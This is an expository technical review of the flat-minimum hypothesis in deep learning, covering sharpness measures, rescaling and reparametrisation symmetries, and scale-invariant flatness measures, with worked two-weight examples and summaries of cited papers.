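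### Logistic loss: arbitrarily flat and still wrong

Confident predictions reduce the curvature under logistic loss, which is cross-entropy for two classes, but not under squared loss. With logistic loss, the curvature with respect to the network's score is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the correct label, and it approaches zero as p approaches 1.

Qiao and Wang (2025), in *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?*, used this to construct flat solutions that fit noise. They take n evenly spaced inputs with any labels at all, and a one-input ReLU network that gives every training point a score of size γ on the correct side. The weights can be chosen so that the top eigenvalue is at most of order

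(n²γ + 1)e^(−γ).

For n = 100, this expression is about 4.5 at γ = 10 and 0.0004 at γ = 20. A network that has memorised random labels can therefore be arbitrarily flat, which is impossible for the same network under squared loss.

Flatness still limits how much the network bends between inputs where it is uncertain, because p(1 − p) is not small there. To turn this into a guarantee, Qiao and Wang assume some generalisation to begin with, namely that the test loss approaches the best possible value as the data grow, however slowly. This holds, for example, if the weights do not grow too quickly with n and training reaches a low enough loss. Flatness then improves the rate of convergence to nearly the best possible one in the region where the true function is uncertain. In their experiments, gradient descent with a constant step size did not reach the overconfident solutions, especially with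 many examples. The counterexample therefore applies to the set of all flat solutions, but not necessarily to those that training finds.

### The same data and four architectures

*Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* (Wen, Li and Ma, 2023) shows the effect of architecture most clearly. Each input is a list of d numbers, all −1 or 1, and the correct answer is the product of the first two. The loss is squared error and the flatness measure is the trace. The paper compares four networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, each trained with SAM on 100 examples with d = 30.

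| Network | Does every flattest perfect fit generalise? | Did the SAM solution generalise? |
|---|---|---|
| No biases in the hidden layer | Yes | Yes |
| Simplified batch normalisation | Yes, under a strong condition on the training set | Yes |
| Biases in the hidden layer | No | No |
| Simplified layer normalisation | No | Yes |

A bias is a constant added to a unit's input. Batch normalisation divides each unit's output by its typical size over the training examples, and layer normalisation divides all the hidden outputs for an example by their overall length.

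With biases, the smallest possible trace follows from a short calculation. Let h be the hidden outputs on one example and v the outgoing weights of the active units. For that example,

‖∇f‖² = (d + 1)‖v‖² + ‖h‖² ≥ 2√(d + 1) × |v·h|.

A perfect fit has v·h equal to 1 or −1, so its trace is at least 4√(d + 1), or about 22.3 for d = 30. Two very different networks reach this minimum. One has four active units, one for each combination of the two relevant inputs, and is right on every possible input. The other has a separate unit for each training example, which is possible because every input is a corner of a cube, and a unit with a bias can be active at one corner and inactive at all the others. This second network outputs 0 on everything outside the training set, so with d = 30 and 100 examples it fails on all but 100 of about a billion possible inputs.

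Without biases, a unit's boundary must pass through the origin, so the unit is active on at least a quarter of all possible inputs and cannot be used to fit just one example. Wen and colleagues proved that, in this case, the flattest perfect fits have small weights overall and a test loss of at most order d/n, up to logarithmic factors, once n exceeds a multiple of d log d.

The SAM results show that a theorem about all the flattest solutions does not determine the outcome of training. With biases, SAM reached a lower trace than gradient descent with a penalty on large weights, but did much worse on test data. With layer normalisation, a memorising network is again among the flattest, yet SAM found a solution that was almost always right on test data. Low trace cannot explain that success, because the memorising network also has a low trace.

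The flattest solutions can also generalise poorly in convex problems, where the training loss has no separate valleys. In a simple model that adds two weighted inputs, all perfect fits are equally flat, but some give wrong answers on new data. Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar (2026), in *Flatness and Generalization*, describe a more elaborate counterexample by Schliserman, Vansover-Hager and Koren (2025). It relies on some input being zero in every training example and on a loss designed for the purpose, so it is weak evidence about ordinary regression or classification.

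### Multi-index models: only the flattest solutions

Vardhan and colleagues prove a positive result for a wider class of tasks, called multi-index models, in which the label depends on only a few directions in the input. For example, the label might depend only on x₁ + x₂ and x₃ − x₄, even though the input has thousands of coordinates. They assume that the inputs are Gaussian, that the number of examples n equals the input dimension d, and that the network has one hidden layer of m ≥ n units without biases.

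The trace of such a network changes when its units are rescaled, even though its function does not. Take a ReLU unit whose incoming weights have length 1 and whose outgoing weight is a. Multiplying the incoming weights by α and dividing a by α makes the unit's contribution to the trace about

α²/2 + a²d / (2α²),

for a loss of half the squared error. With a = 1 and d = 100, this is 50.5 at α = 1 and reaches its minimum, 10, at α² = 10. In general the minimum is |a|√d. Vardhan and colleagues therefore compare networks at their flattest rescaling, where the trace of a ReLU network is roughly √d times the sum of the sizes of its outgoing weights.

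They then compare two kinds of perfect fit. For ReLU units, the smallest possible trace of a perfect fit is of order √d. If the network is misaligned, meaning that all its units respond to directions nearly perpendicular to the ones that matter, a perfect fit has a trace of order at least d. With d = 10,000, these values are 100 and 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The labels are almost random relative to the outputs of misaligned units, and fitting n unrelated numbers takes much larger outgoing weights than fitting a pattern the units can represent. Rescaling cannot close the gap, because both figures already assume the best rescaling.

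Being merely flat is not enough, however. Suppose a bound promises a low test loss for every perfect fit with a trace up to T. Once T is large enough to include a bad fit, the bound must allow a high test loss, and so it is empty. Vardhan and colleagues put this point at T of order

(dn)^(c/(c+1)) × m^(−(c−1)/(c+1)),

where c is 1 for ReLU units and 2 for units that square their inputs. With n = d and m proportional to n, this is of order d in both cases, while the smallest trace is of order √d for ReLU units and d^(1/3) for squaring units. Their theorem shows only that misaligned networks have at least this trace, not that they reach it, so the exact threshold is less certain than the formula suggests. Other kinds of bad fit could also have a smaller trace.

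The guarantee therefore covers only fits whose trace is within a constant factor of the minimum. For these fits, test loss approaches the best possible value as n grows, at a rate no faster than n^(−1/2). The guarantee also requires at least 2n units, a true function that a network of the same type can represent almost exactly, and noise that shrinks faster than 1/√(mn). For n = 10,000 and m = 20,000, 1/√(mn) is about 0.00007, compared with labels of size about 1. With more noise, every perfect fit must also fit the noise, and all of them become about as sharp as the misaligned ones.

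The theorem also does not show that all flattest solutions generalise. It holds with high probability for any one network, but Vardhan and colleagues could not extend it to all the flattest networks at once. The network found by training depends on the data, so it might be one of the exceptions.

They also argue that the result carries over to networks with biases, but there the guarantee cannot hold for every flattest solution. They reason that the memorising construction of Wen and colleagues works only if every training input is a corner of the shape that the inputs span, which they consider unlikely for Gaussian data. But when there are no more examples than dimensions, random points are always corners, just as three random points in a plane form a triangle. The construction therefore works here too, and gives a memorising network with the smallest possible trace.

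Vardhan and colleagues tested the theory on networks with 100 inputs, 500 examples and 5,000 units. They chose incoming weights with varying degrees of alignment and solved for the flattest outgoing weights. When the label was a sum of functions of five directions, flatter solutions had lower test loss for every type of unit they tried. When the label depended on one direction, this relationship held for squaring units and a variant of ReLU, but not for ReLU itself, where poorly aligned networks were flat and had high test loss. The relationship also failed when the label depended on half the inputs, which this kind of network cannot represent well. Andriushchenko and colleagues also found, in a different simple model, that the right measure of sharpness depends heavily on the data.

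## Does flatness change when the same network is written with different weights?

In a ReLU network, two different settings of the weights can compute exactly the same function, and one can be much sharper than the other. Both settings have the same test error, so their difference in sharpness does not affect how well they generalise. This is the best-known objection to the flat-minimum hypothesis, and Laurent Dinh, Razvan Pascanu, Samy Bengio and Yoshua Bengio set it out in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*.

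### Rescaling a ReLU network

Doubling the input to a ReLU unit doubles its output. If we multiply all the weights entering a hidden layer, and any biases in that layer, by a positive number α and divide all the weights leaving it by α, the network's output stays the same.

The smallest example has one input, one hidden unit and two weights:

f(x) = w₂ × relu(w₁x).

Suppose the only training example is the input 1 with the answer 1, and the loss is half the squared error. For positive w₁, the training loss is ½(w₁w₂ − 1)², so every pair (w₁, w₂) = (a, 1/a) with positive a fits the example perfectly. All these pairs compute the same function, which returns x for positive inputs and 0 for the rest.

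At the minimum (a, 1/a), the Hessian has rows (1/a², 1) and (1, a²). One eigenvalue is 0, and the other equals the trace, a² + 1/a².

The flat radius depends on the worst corner of the box, where both weights increase by b. The output there exceeds 1 by b(a + 1/a) + b², and the loss has risen by τ when this excess reaches √(2τ).

| Weights (w₁, w₂) | Output for x = 3 | Trace | Flat radius b at τ = 0.01 | Largest rise in loss within a distance of 0.1 |
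|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 3 | 2 | 0.068 | 0.011 |
| (10, 0.1) | 3 | 100.01 | 0.014 | 0.50 |
| (100, 0.01) | 3 | 10,000 | 0.0014 | 50 |

(The quadratic approximation gives 0.071 for the first flat radius.) By every measure in the table, the second network is sharper than the first and the third is sharper than the second, although all three compute the same function. So b shares the older measures' problem of changing when the same function is written with different weights.

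### How far the problem goes

Dinh and colleagues proved that the example is typical. When the first layer of a ReLU network is multiplied by α and the next layer is divided by α, the second derivatives within the first layer are divided by α² and those within the next layer are multiplied by α². The mixed derivatives, which involve one weight from each layer, stay the same.

We can therefore make the top eigenvalue as large as we like. If the Hessian at a minimum is not entirely zero, at least one of its diagonal entries is positive. If that entry, γ, belongs to a weight in the first layer, dividing that layer by k and multiplying the next by k changes γ to k²γ. The top eigenvalue is at least as large as any diagonal entry, so it grows at least as fast as k², and so does the trace.

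Rescaling a deeper network can make many directions steep. This is a stronger objection to flatness than a few steep directions, which trained networks usually have anyway. Each layer's weights can be multiplied by a different factor, as long as the factors multiply to 1. Dinh and colleagues shrink every layer except the one with the fewest weights, and enlarge that one to compensate. If the Hessian has r non-zero eigenvalues and the smallest layer has m weights, at least r − m eigenvalues can then exceed any chosen number. With r = 5,000 and m = 1,000, that makes at least 4,000 steep directions. The theorem guarantees no steep directions when m is at least r.

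A different argument applies to ε-sharpness. If the first layer is shrunk until its total length is ε, a step of length ε can set the whole layer to zero, and the network then gives the same output for every input. The sharpness is therefore at least the gap in loss between a constant prediction and the trained network. This also holds for the box that Keskar and colleagues used. Dinh and colleagues could not find a similar construction for a version of ε-sharpness that searches for the highest loss only within a random low-dimensional slice of the weight space.

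The same argument works for b. Once every weight in a layer is smaller than b in magnitude, the box contains the point where the whole layer is zero. For any tolerance below the gap in loss between that point and the minimum, rescaling can therefore make the flat radius as small as we like.

Volume flatness fails in the opposite way, because it is infinite for every minimum. In the two-weight example at τ = 0.01, the low-loss region is the strip where w₁w₂ lies between about 0.86 and 1.14. The strip gets thinner as w₁ grows, but its area is 0.65 between w₁ = 1 and w₁ = 10, and each further tenfold increase in w₁ adds another 0.65, so the total area is infinite. For larger networks, the proof rescales a small box inside the low-loss region. If the first layer has n₁ weights and the second n₂, rescaling by α multiplies the box's volume by α^(n₁−n₂). When the layers differ in size, a suitable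 α makes this factor as large as we like. When they are the same size, repeated rescaling produces infinitely many separate boxes of equal volume, so their total volume is infinite.

For the other measures, the theorems show that rescaling can make a copy arbitrarily sharp, but not that it can make one arbitrarily flat. In the example, no copy has a trace below 2 or a flat radius above 0.068. The theorems therefore refute the claim that a sharp minimum must generalise badly, but they leave open whether a flat one must generalise well. This is why Vardhan and colleagues could still prove a result about flatness by comparing networks at their flattest rescaling.

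The flat radius for training error can be large just because the weights are large. The linear classifier from earlier, with w = 1 and c = 0, has a flat radius of 0.5 for zero training error. With w = 10 and c = 0, it makes the same decisions but has a flat radius of 5. Likewise, multiplying every weight in a ReLU network without biases by 10 leaves every decision unchanged and makes the flat radius ten times as large.

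Real networks have far more of this freedom than the example does. As *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) points out, each hidden unit has its own scaling factor, so some of the flat directions in the loss surface come from how the weights represent the function. Reordering the hidden units also leaves the function unchanged, but this is harmless because it only changes the order of the weights.

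Transformers, the networks behind most language models, have an even larger symmetry. Their attention layers, which combine information from different words, depend on certain weight matrices G and H only through the product GHᵀ. For any invertible matrix A, replacing G with GA⁻¹ and H with HAᵀ leaves the product unchanged. Da Silva, Dangel and Oore calculate in *Hide & Seek* (2025) that this makes half the dimensions of a standard attention layer redundant. They suspect that curvature can vary even more between equivalent transformers than between equivalent ReLU networks.

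### Changing the variables

Rescaling moves the network to a different point on the same loss surface. A change of variables keeps the network where it is and redraws the surface around it. If the old weights are a smooth function of some new ones, w = g(v), then the Hessian at a minimum becomes

JᵀHJ,

where J is the matrix of slopes of the old weights with respect to the new ones.

In the two-weight example, suppose a programmer stores u = w₁/10 and v = 10w₂ instead of w₁ and w₂. The loss becomes ½(uv − 1)², which has the same form as the original. The solution (1, 1), which was the flatter of the two, is now at u = 0.1 and v = 10, where the trace is 100.01. The solution (10, 0.1) is now at u = 1 and v = 1, where the trace is 2, so it has become the flatter one.

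A curved change of variables can also reorder minima that compute different functions. Take a loss with a single weight and two minima, at w = 0 and w = 1, each with curvature 1. Dinh and colleagues give a family of transformations that includes

v = w(w² + 0.01)^p.

With p = ½, the curvatures become 100 at the first minimum and 0.25 at the second. With p = −¼, they become 0.1 and 3.9. Each value of w still gives the same predictions and test error. Other transformations in their paper change the surface only inside a ball around one chosen minimum, so they can sharpen or flatten that minimum by itself.

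Some common training methods change the variables in this way. Weight normalisation, for example, writes a unit's incoming weights as a length s times a direction v/‖v‖. The length of v then has no effect on the network's output, so lengthening v can make a minimum arbitrarily flat with respect to v, and shortening it can make the minimum arbitrarily sharp.

One solution might be to ignore the weights and measure how strongly the network's output responds to small changes in its input. Dinh and colleagues note that this measure also depends on how we represent the input. If pixel values run from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, the same network's slopes are 255 times smaller.

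### How weight decay reversed a plot

The two-weight copies were constructed deliberately, but ordinary training can produce a similar effect. In *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2017) trained a nine-layer image network on CIFAR-10 with batches of 128 and of 8,192 images, and plotted the loss along the straight line between the two solutions. Without weight decay, a penalty that shrinks the weights during training, the small-batch solution lay in a wide valley and the large-batch solution in a narrow one, as Keskar and colleagues had found. With weight decay, the small-batch solution looked sharper. The small-batch network did better on test data in both cases.

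Weight size accounts for the reversal. The network used batch normalisation, so the overall size of a unit's incoming weights doesn't affect what the network computes. But a step of fixed length disturbs small weights more than large ones, so a solution with small weights looks sharper.

Batch size affects the size of the weights because both networks trained for the same number of passes through the data, and one pass gives about 390 updates with batches of 128 but only 6 with batches of 8,192. Without weight decay, the weights keep growing during training, so the small-batch network ended with larger weights. With weight decay, each update also shrinks the weights, and the small-batch network ended with smaller ones.

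Li and colleagues proposed filter normalisation to remove this effect from plots. A filter is the group of weights that feeds one unit or one output channel. The method draws a random direction d in the space of weights and rescales the part of d that belongs to each filter j, so that it is as long as the filter's own weights:

dⱼ → (dⱼ / ‖dⱼ‖) × ‖wⱼ‖.

The plot then shows the loss at w + td for a range of t. Filters with larger weights move further.

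In the two-weight example, each weight is its own filter, so a normalised direction changes w₁ by ±ta and w₂ by ±t/a. If both increase, the loss is ½((1 + t)² − 1)², which does not depend on a. At t = 0.1 it is 0.022 for every copy. If both weights instead increase by 0.1 without normalisation, the loss is 0.022 at (1, 1) and 0.52 at (10, 0.1).

Filter normalisation made the plotted differences between small-batch and large-batch solutions much smaller. The large-batch solutions looked slightly sharper and had higher test error, with or without weight decay. Normalising whole layers instead of filters worked less well, and in one case the flatter-looking network had the higher test error.

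These comparisons are limited evidence for the flat-minimum hypothesis. Li and colleagues judged sharpness by eye along one or two random directions, which mostly reflect average curvature and can miss a few steep directions. They also favoured filter normalisation partly because it made sharpness agree with test error, so the agreement is weaker evidence than if they had fixed the normalisation beforehand. Their weight decay result doesn't depend on that choice, and it means that unnormalised plots from networks with different weight sizes are not comparable.

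### Does training reach the sharp copies?

The objection applies to using flatness to predict performance on unseen data. Flatness can still predict what happens when the weights themselves change, as in continual learning, fine-tuning or rounding. If both weights in the example increase by 0.05, the loss rises to 0.005 at (1, 1) and to 0.13 at (10, 0.1), so the second network is more fragile even though both compute the same function before the change.

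The usual reply is that the rescaled copies exist but training doesn't find them. If training always ends near a = 1, sharpness could still separate trained networks that do well on unseen data from those that do badly.

Theory gives this reply some support. Du, Hu and Lee (2018), in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*, proved that under gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the sum of the squared incoming weights minus the sum of the squared outgoing weights stays constant for every hidden ReLU unit. In the example, w₁² − w₂² therefore never changes. If training starts at (0.1, 0.2), the difference stays at −0.03, and training ends at about a = 0.99, with a trace only slightly above 2. To end at (10, 0.1), w₁ would have to be about 10 at the start. Standard initial weights are roughly balanced between layers, so the layers stay roughly balanced.

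In this example, the step size and weight decay both work against copies with a far from 1. With a step size of 0.1, gradient descent cannot settle where the top eigenvalue exceeds 2/0.1, or 20, which rules out copies with a above about 4.5 or below about 0.22. Weight decay favours the copy with the smallest sum of squared weights, which is a = 1.

But the conservation law of Du and colleagues holds exactly only for infinitely small steps and no weight decay. For ordinary step sizes, they proved approximate versions only for matrix factorisation, a much simpler model. Weight size can also change in ways that balance between layers doesn't control, as it did in the batch-normalised networks of Li and colleagues when the batch size and weight decay changed. So the reply is reasonable for comparing networks trained with the same recipe, but much weaker when the recipes differ.

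In *Improving Convergence and Generalization Using Parameter Symmetries*, Zhao, Walters and colleagues (2023) trained 100 small networks on each of three image datasets, varying only the initial weights. Average loss under random weight changes correlated with validation loss at 0.70 on MNIST, 0.79 on Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and 0.90 on CIFAR-10. So flatness can still correlate with validation loss among networks trained the same way, even though rewriting a network with different weights can change its flatness. Their measure does not subtract the loss at the trained weights, so some of the correlation may come from differences in how well the networks fitted the training data.

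Zhao and colleagues also moved networks along their symmetries during training, which changes sharpness while leaving the function nearly the same. On CIFAR-10, one move to a flatter point after 20 passes through the data lowered validation loss slightly, and a move to a sharper point had no effect. If sharpness caused poor generalisation, the sharper networks should have generalised worse. The test is imperfect because the moves preserved the loss only on the batch of images used to compute them. Zhao and colleagues compare the resulting disturbance to a restart of training. Training also continued after each move, so the networks may not have stayed sharp or flat.

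### Which distance should flatness use?

Another reply is that flatness changes under a change of variables only because the ruler changes too. Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig (2023), in *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization*, make the ruler explicit as a metric G, a matrix that assigns a length to every small step in weight space. Ordinary distance corresponds to the identity matrix. Instead of the Hessian H, they take the trace, determinant or eigenvalues of

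G⁻¹H.

If G follows the weights through a change of variables, in the same way that H does, none of these quantities changes.

When the programmer stores u = w₁/10 and v = 10w₂, a step in u changes w₁ by ten times as much, and a step in v changes w₂ by a tenth as much. The metric in the new variables therefore has diagonal entries 100 and 0.01. At the solution w = (1, 1), the Hessian in the new variables has the same diagonal entries. Dividing each diagonal entry of the Hessian by the matching entry of the metric gives 1 and 1, so the trace is 2, as it was in the original weights.

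Kristiadi and colleagues show that a careless change of variables can alter a score used to choose between models. The score includes the determinant of the Hessian. For one trained network, it was −212.7 in the original weights and −227.1 after they rewrote the weights with weight normalisation, although the network's fit to the data was identical.

This fixes comparisons across parametrisations but doesn't remove the problem of rescaling. With ordinary distance in the original weights, the traces at (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) are still 2 and 100.01, whatever variables we use to compute them. Kristiadi and colleagues leave symmetry to future work. They also emphasise that any metric gives consistent answers if it transforms correctly. Consistency therefore can't decide which metric is right, since someone who began with u and v and used ordinary distance there would consistently find that (10,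 0.1) is the flatter solution.

One option is to measure flatness with the metric that the optimiser implies. Plain gradient descent uses ordinary distance, while Adam, which scales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, implies a metric built from those gradients. Using each optimiser's metric, Kristiadi and colleagues found that Adam reached much sharper minima than SGD. This choice makes sense for studying where an optimiser can settle, but it doesn't explain why the resulting flatness should predict test error.

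*Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) uses the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much the network's predicted probabilities change when the weights move. Its appeal is that it measures distance between functions instead of distance between weight vectors. In an over-parametrised network, though, some weight changes do not affect the predictions. The Fisher matrix assigns these changes zero length, so it has no inverse and is not a valid metric.

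In the two-weight example with squared error, the Fisher matrix on the training example equals the Hessian at every perfect fit. If we ignore the direction of zero length, dividing one by the other gives a trace of 1 for every copy, which is the invariance we wanted. But the same cancellation happens in any network that fits the training data perfectly under squared loss. The trace then only counts the directions that the training data constrain, so we cannot use it to distinguish a solution that generalises from one that memorises. Adding a small constant to the diagonal makes the matrix invertible, but the trace then depends on a again.

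A third option is to require all weight settings giving the same function to be equally flat. Da Silva and colleagues do this with metrics that respect the symmetries, and Miyagawa (2026), in *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization*, treats all these settings as a single point and measures curvature there. The requirement doesn't determine which of two different functions is flatter, and that is the comparison that matters for generalisation. Da Silva and colleagues acknowledge that more than one metric meets the requirement, and Miyagawa assumes the metric is fixed in advance.

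Measuring volume requires a similar choice. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, found infinite volumes in practice, for example in a small digit classifier where some pixels were never used in the validation images. They replaced ordinary volume with the probability that random initial weights fall inside the region, which is always finite. If w₁ and w₂ both come from a standard normal distribution, the endless strip in the two-weight example has a probability of about 2%. Their estimate counts only the points that a straight line from the trained weights can reach without leaving the region, so it can still differ between rescaled copies.

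PAC-Bayes theory builds the choice of distance into its generalisation bound through the prior. The KL divergence between the noisy network and the prior stays the same when both go through the same change of variables, but rescaling the network without transforming the prior in the same way changes the bound. In the example, with a Gaussian prior centred on zero, the copy at (10, 0.1) has 50 times the squared length of (1, 1) and tolerates only a fiftieth of the noise variance, so its KL term is 2,500 times larger. Two copies of the same function can have different bounds because each bound is only an upper limit, which can be loose for one copy and tight for another. We still have to choose the prior, but we can judge it by how tight a bound it gives.

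## Can flatness be measured so that rescaling the weights does not change it?

It can, most simply by measuring each weight's movement as a fraction of the weight's size. But rescaling is only one way to rewrite a network without changing its function, and a measure that stays the same under every such rewriting can still give a good solution and a bad one the same score.

### A box that grows with the weights

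The two-weight network f(x) = w₂ × relu(w₁x) fits its one training example perfectly at every pair (a, 1/a). Let each weight move by up to a fraction ρ of its own size, instead of by a fixed b. The weights become a(1 + s) and (1/a)(1 + t), with s and t between −ρ and ρ, and their product is

(1 + s)(1 + t).

Because a cancels, the training loss depends only on s and t. Its value at the worst corner is ½((1 + ρ)² − 1)², which reaches τ = 0.01 at ρ ≈ 0.068. The networks (1, 1) and (100, 0.01) therefore both have a relative radius of about 0.068, although their flat radii b are 0.068 and 0.0014.

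The same argument works for networks of any size. A rescaling multiplies each weight wᵢ by a positive factor cᵢ. If a weight moves to wᵢ(1 + sᵢ) in the original network, the corresponding weight in the rescaled copy moves to cᵢwᵢ(1 + sᵢ). The two networks are still rescaled copies of each other, so they have the same loss. The argument also extends from ReLU units to units whose output grows as the p-th power of their input. For these, *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* gives the rescaling rule of multiplying the incoming weights by c and dividing the outgoing weight by cᵖ.

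For a linear classifier with margins mᵢ, the relative radius for zero training error is

ρ = minᵢ mᵢ / (|c| + Σⱼ|wⱼxᵢⱼ|).

Multiplying every weight by 10 multiplies the numerator and denominator of ρ by 10, so ρ does not change. The classifiers with w = 1 and w = 10 (and c = 0) both have ρ = 1, although their b values are 0.5 and 5. But a bias of zero cannot move in this box, because any fraction of zero is zero. Changing c from 0 to 0.2 raises b from 0.5 to 0.6 but lowers ρ from 1 to 0.82. So when two classifiers differ, one can be flatter by b and the other flatter by ρ.

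Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Create and Find Flatness*, use the weight-scaled box for continual learning. (They are not the group behind F2M, although the first two surnames match.) Once a task has been learned with weights w*, the method keeps every weight between w* − ρ|w*| and w* + ρ|w*| during the next task. With ρ = 0.05, a weight of 0.3 can move by 0.015 and a weight of 0.003 by 0.00015, whereas F2M gives both the same room. To make the region flat beforehand, each training step lowers the loss at w + ε, where

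ε = ρ × w²g / ‖wg‖.

Here g is the gradient, and the products are taken weight by weight. Every such step satisfies ‖ε/w‖ = ρ, so it ends on an ellipsoid that fits inside the box. Relative to the size of the weights, the corners of the box are √N times as far out as the ellipsoid, or a thousand times for a million weights. The clamp therefore lets the weights reach points where the loss was never evaluated during training.

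### Adaptive sharpness

Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *ASAM*, define adaptive sharpness as

max L(w + δ) − L(w), over every δ with ‖T⁻¹δ‖ ≤ ρ,

where T is a diagonal matrix that holds a scale for each weight. If the scales are |wᵢ| and the length of a vector is its largest entry, the region is the weight-scaled box. With ordinary length it is the ellipsoid. Their proof of invariance requires that a rescaling of the weights changes the scales by the same factors.

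The choice of scales determines which rescalings cancel. Kwon and colleagues reject a single scale per layer because it cancels a factor applied to the whole layer but not separate factors for its units. They accept one scale per filter, which Li and colleagues use in their loss plots, but this works only in some cases. Suppose a filter has weights 3 and 4 on two units in the layer below, so its length is 5. Rescaling the first unit multiplies its incoming weights by 10 and divides its outgoing weights by 10, so the 3 becomes 0.3. The distance this weight may move should also shrink tenfold, from 5ρ to 0.5ρ, but it falls only to 4.01ρ because the filter's length is now 4.01. One scale per filter gives exact invariance if all the units in the layer below share one factor, or if batch normalisation already cancels each filter's size.

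Kwon and colleagues tested the version with one scale per weight. They trained WideResNet-28-2, an image network, on CIFAR-10 with 625 combinations of batch size, learning rate, weight decay and dropout (switching off random units during training). They kept the networks with training accuracy above 99% and computed the Kendall rank correlation between each measure and the generalisation gap in loss. The first row of the table pools all the networks, and the other rows compare networks that differ in only one setting.

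| Setting varied | Sharpness, box | Adaptive sharpness, box | Sharpness, ball | Adaptive sharpness, ellipsoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.257 | 0.616 | 0.174 | 0.636 |
| Batch size | 0.777 | 0.817 | 0.667 | 0.696 |
| Learning rate | 0.797 | 0.806 | 0.563 | 0.577 |
| Weight decay | −0.469 | 0.656 | −0.297 | 0.534 |
| Dropout | 0.161 | 0.225 | 0.102 | −0.092 |

Most of adaptive sharpness's improvement over plain sharpness comes from the networks trained with different amounts of weight decay. Weight decay changes the size of the weights, so plain sharpness ranked those networks the wrong way round. Adaptive sharpness did only slightly better when the batch size or the learning rate varied. The figures are also optimistic, because Kwon and colleagues chose the ρ for each measure that gave the highest correlation with the generalisation gap on these same networks.

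The generalisation bound based on adaptive sharpness changes when the weights are rescaled, even though adaptive sharpness itself does not. The bound adds a term that increases with ‖w‖²/ρ², so two rescaled copies of a network with equal adaptive sharpness can still have different bounds.

### Normalised flat minima

PAC-Bayes theory leads to a scale-free measure by letting the noise differ between weights. Suppose weight i, with curvature hᵢ, receives noise of variance σᵢ², and the prior is centred on zero with the same variance. The noise raises the loss by ½hᵢσᵢ² on average, and the weight adds wᵢ²/(2σᵢ²) to the KL divergence. If the KL divergence counts λ times as much as the loss, the best variance is |wᵢ|√(λ/hᵢ). The total cost is then √λ times

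|w₁|√h₁ + |w₂|√h₂ + … + |w_N|√h_N.

At the solution (a, 1/a), the two curvatures are 1/a² and a², so each term is 1 and the sum is 2 for every a.

The normalised flat minima of Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2020) also come from a PAC-Bayes analysis, but they set the scales by unit instead of by weight. Because there are fewer scales to choose, a strict bound needs a smaller correction for choosing the noise after seeing the data. However, Kwon and colleagues point out that the method requires a point where the slope of the loss is zero. Training with cross-entropy usually stops before reaching one.

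### Relative flatness

Petzka and colleagues (2021) proposed a measure for a single layer. If the rows w₁, w₂, … of the weight matrix W feed the layer's units, relative flatness is

κ = Σₛ Σₜ ⟨wₛ, wₜ⟩ × trace(Hₛₜ),

where ⟨wₛ, wₜ⟩ is the dot product of two rows and Hₛₜ is the part of the Hessian that pairs the weights of row s with those of row t. Despite the name, a low κ means a flat solution. For a layer with one unit, κ is the squared length of its weights times the trace. In the two-weight network, the outgoing weight 1/a has curvature a², so κ is 1 for every a.

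The formula connects movements of the weights to movements of the data. Let φ be the features, which are the inputs to the layer. For any matrix A,

(W + WA)φ = W(φ + Aφ),

so changing the weights in proportion to themselves has the same effect as changing the features. If A has independent random entries with mean zero and variance σ², the training loss near a minimum rises by ½σ²κ on average. A low κ therefore means that the network still fits when its training examples shift slightly in feature space. New examples might resemble such shifted copies. As da Silva and colleagues summarise the argument, the generalisation gap splits into one term for how well the training examples represent the data and another for this robustness.

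Taleghani, Mohammadi and Marchetti (2026), in *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models*, restate the resulting bound. With n training examples and m features, the generalisation gap in loss is, with probability 1 − Δ, at most about

n^(−2/(4+m)) × (κ/(2m) + C₁ + C₂/√Δ),

where C₁ and C₂ depend on how the data are distributed. The bound has two conditions on the data. The examples must have a smooth density in feature space, and the correct labels must be approximately locally constant, which means that examples with nearly the same features nearly always have the same label. Random labels violate the second condition, and so do features that place cats and dogs close together. The measure cannot detect the violation, because κ depends only on the training examples and not on the correct labels between them.

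The bound is also weak for large networks. ResNet-18 passes 512 features to its last layer, so with 50,000 examples the factor in front is 0.96. Halving it would take about 10⁷⁷ times as many examples.

Relative flatness, κ, also changes with the network's confidence, although rescaling layers in a way that preserves the function has no effect on it. In a two-class network with a single score s = w·φ, where w and φ point in the same direction, κ on one example is s²p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the correct label. When p is 0.99, κ is 0.21. Doubling w makes the network more confident without changing any decision, and it lowers κ to 0.0086, so the network is 24 times flatter by this measure.

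### Relative flatness for convolutional networks

Taleghani and colleagues derived a formula for image networks that average each feature over all positions in the image just before the final classification. If φ̄ is the vector of averaged features, kₜ the weights for class t and pₜ the probability of that class, their measure is the mean over images of

‖φ̄‖² × Σₜ ‖kₜ‖² pₜ(1 − pₜ).

A formula of this kind needs no estimate of the Hessian. For one test layer with 100 filters and a batch of 100 inputs, it took 0.016 seconds, compared with 3.4 seconds for Hutchinson's method with 500 random draws.

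The formula leaves out the terms of κ that pair different classes, so it can change when κ does not. For example, if two classes have weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) and an image has features (1, 1), each class has a probability of ½, and κ and the shorter formula both equal 1. Adding (10, 0) to the weights of both classes raises their scores equally on every image, so no probability changes. κ stays at 1, but the shorter formula rises to 111.

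To test the measure, Taleghani and colleagues took a ResNet-18 already trained on ImageNet, a large set of photographs, and trained 84 versions of it further on CIFAR-10, varying the optimiser, learning rate, batch size and random seed. The Spearman correlation (another rank score from −1 to 1) between the measure and the generalisation gap was 0.76. The paper defines this gap in loss, but the values it lists match a gap in accuracy. Some of that correlation reflects the choice of optimiser, because SGD gave flatter solutions and smaller gaps than AdamW at every learning rate. The correlation was lower for two other image networks, at 0.44 for DenseNet-121 and 0.12 for VGG-16.

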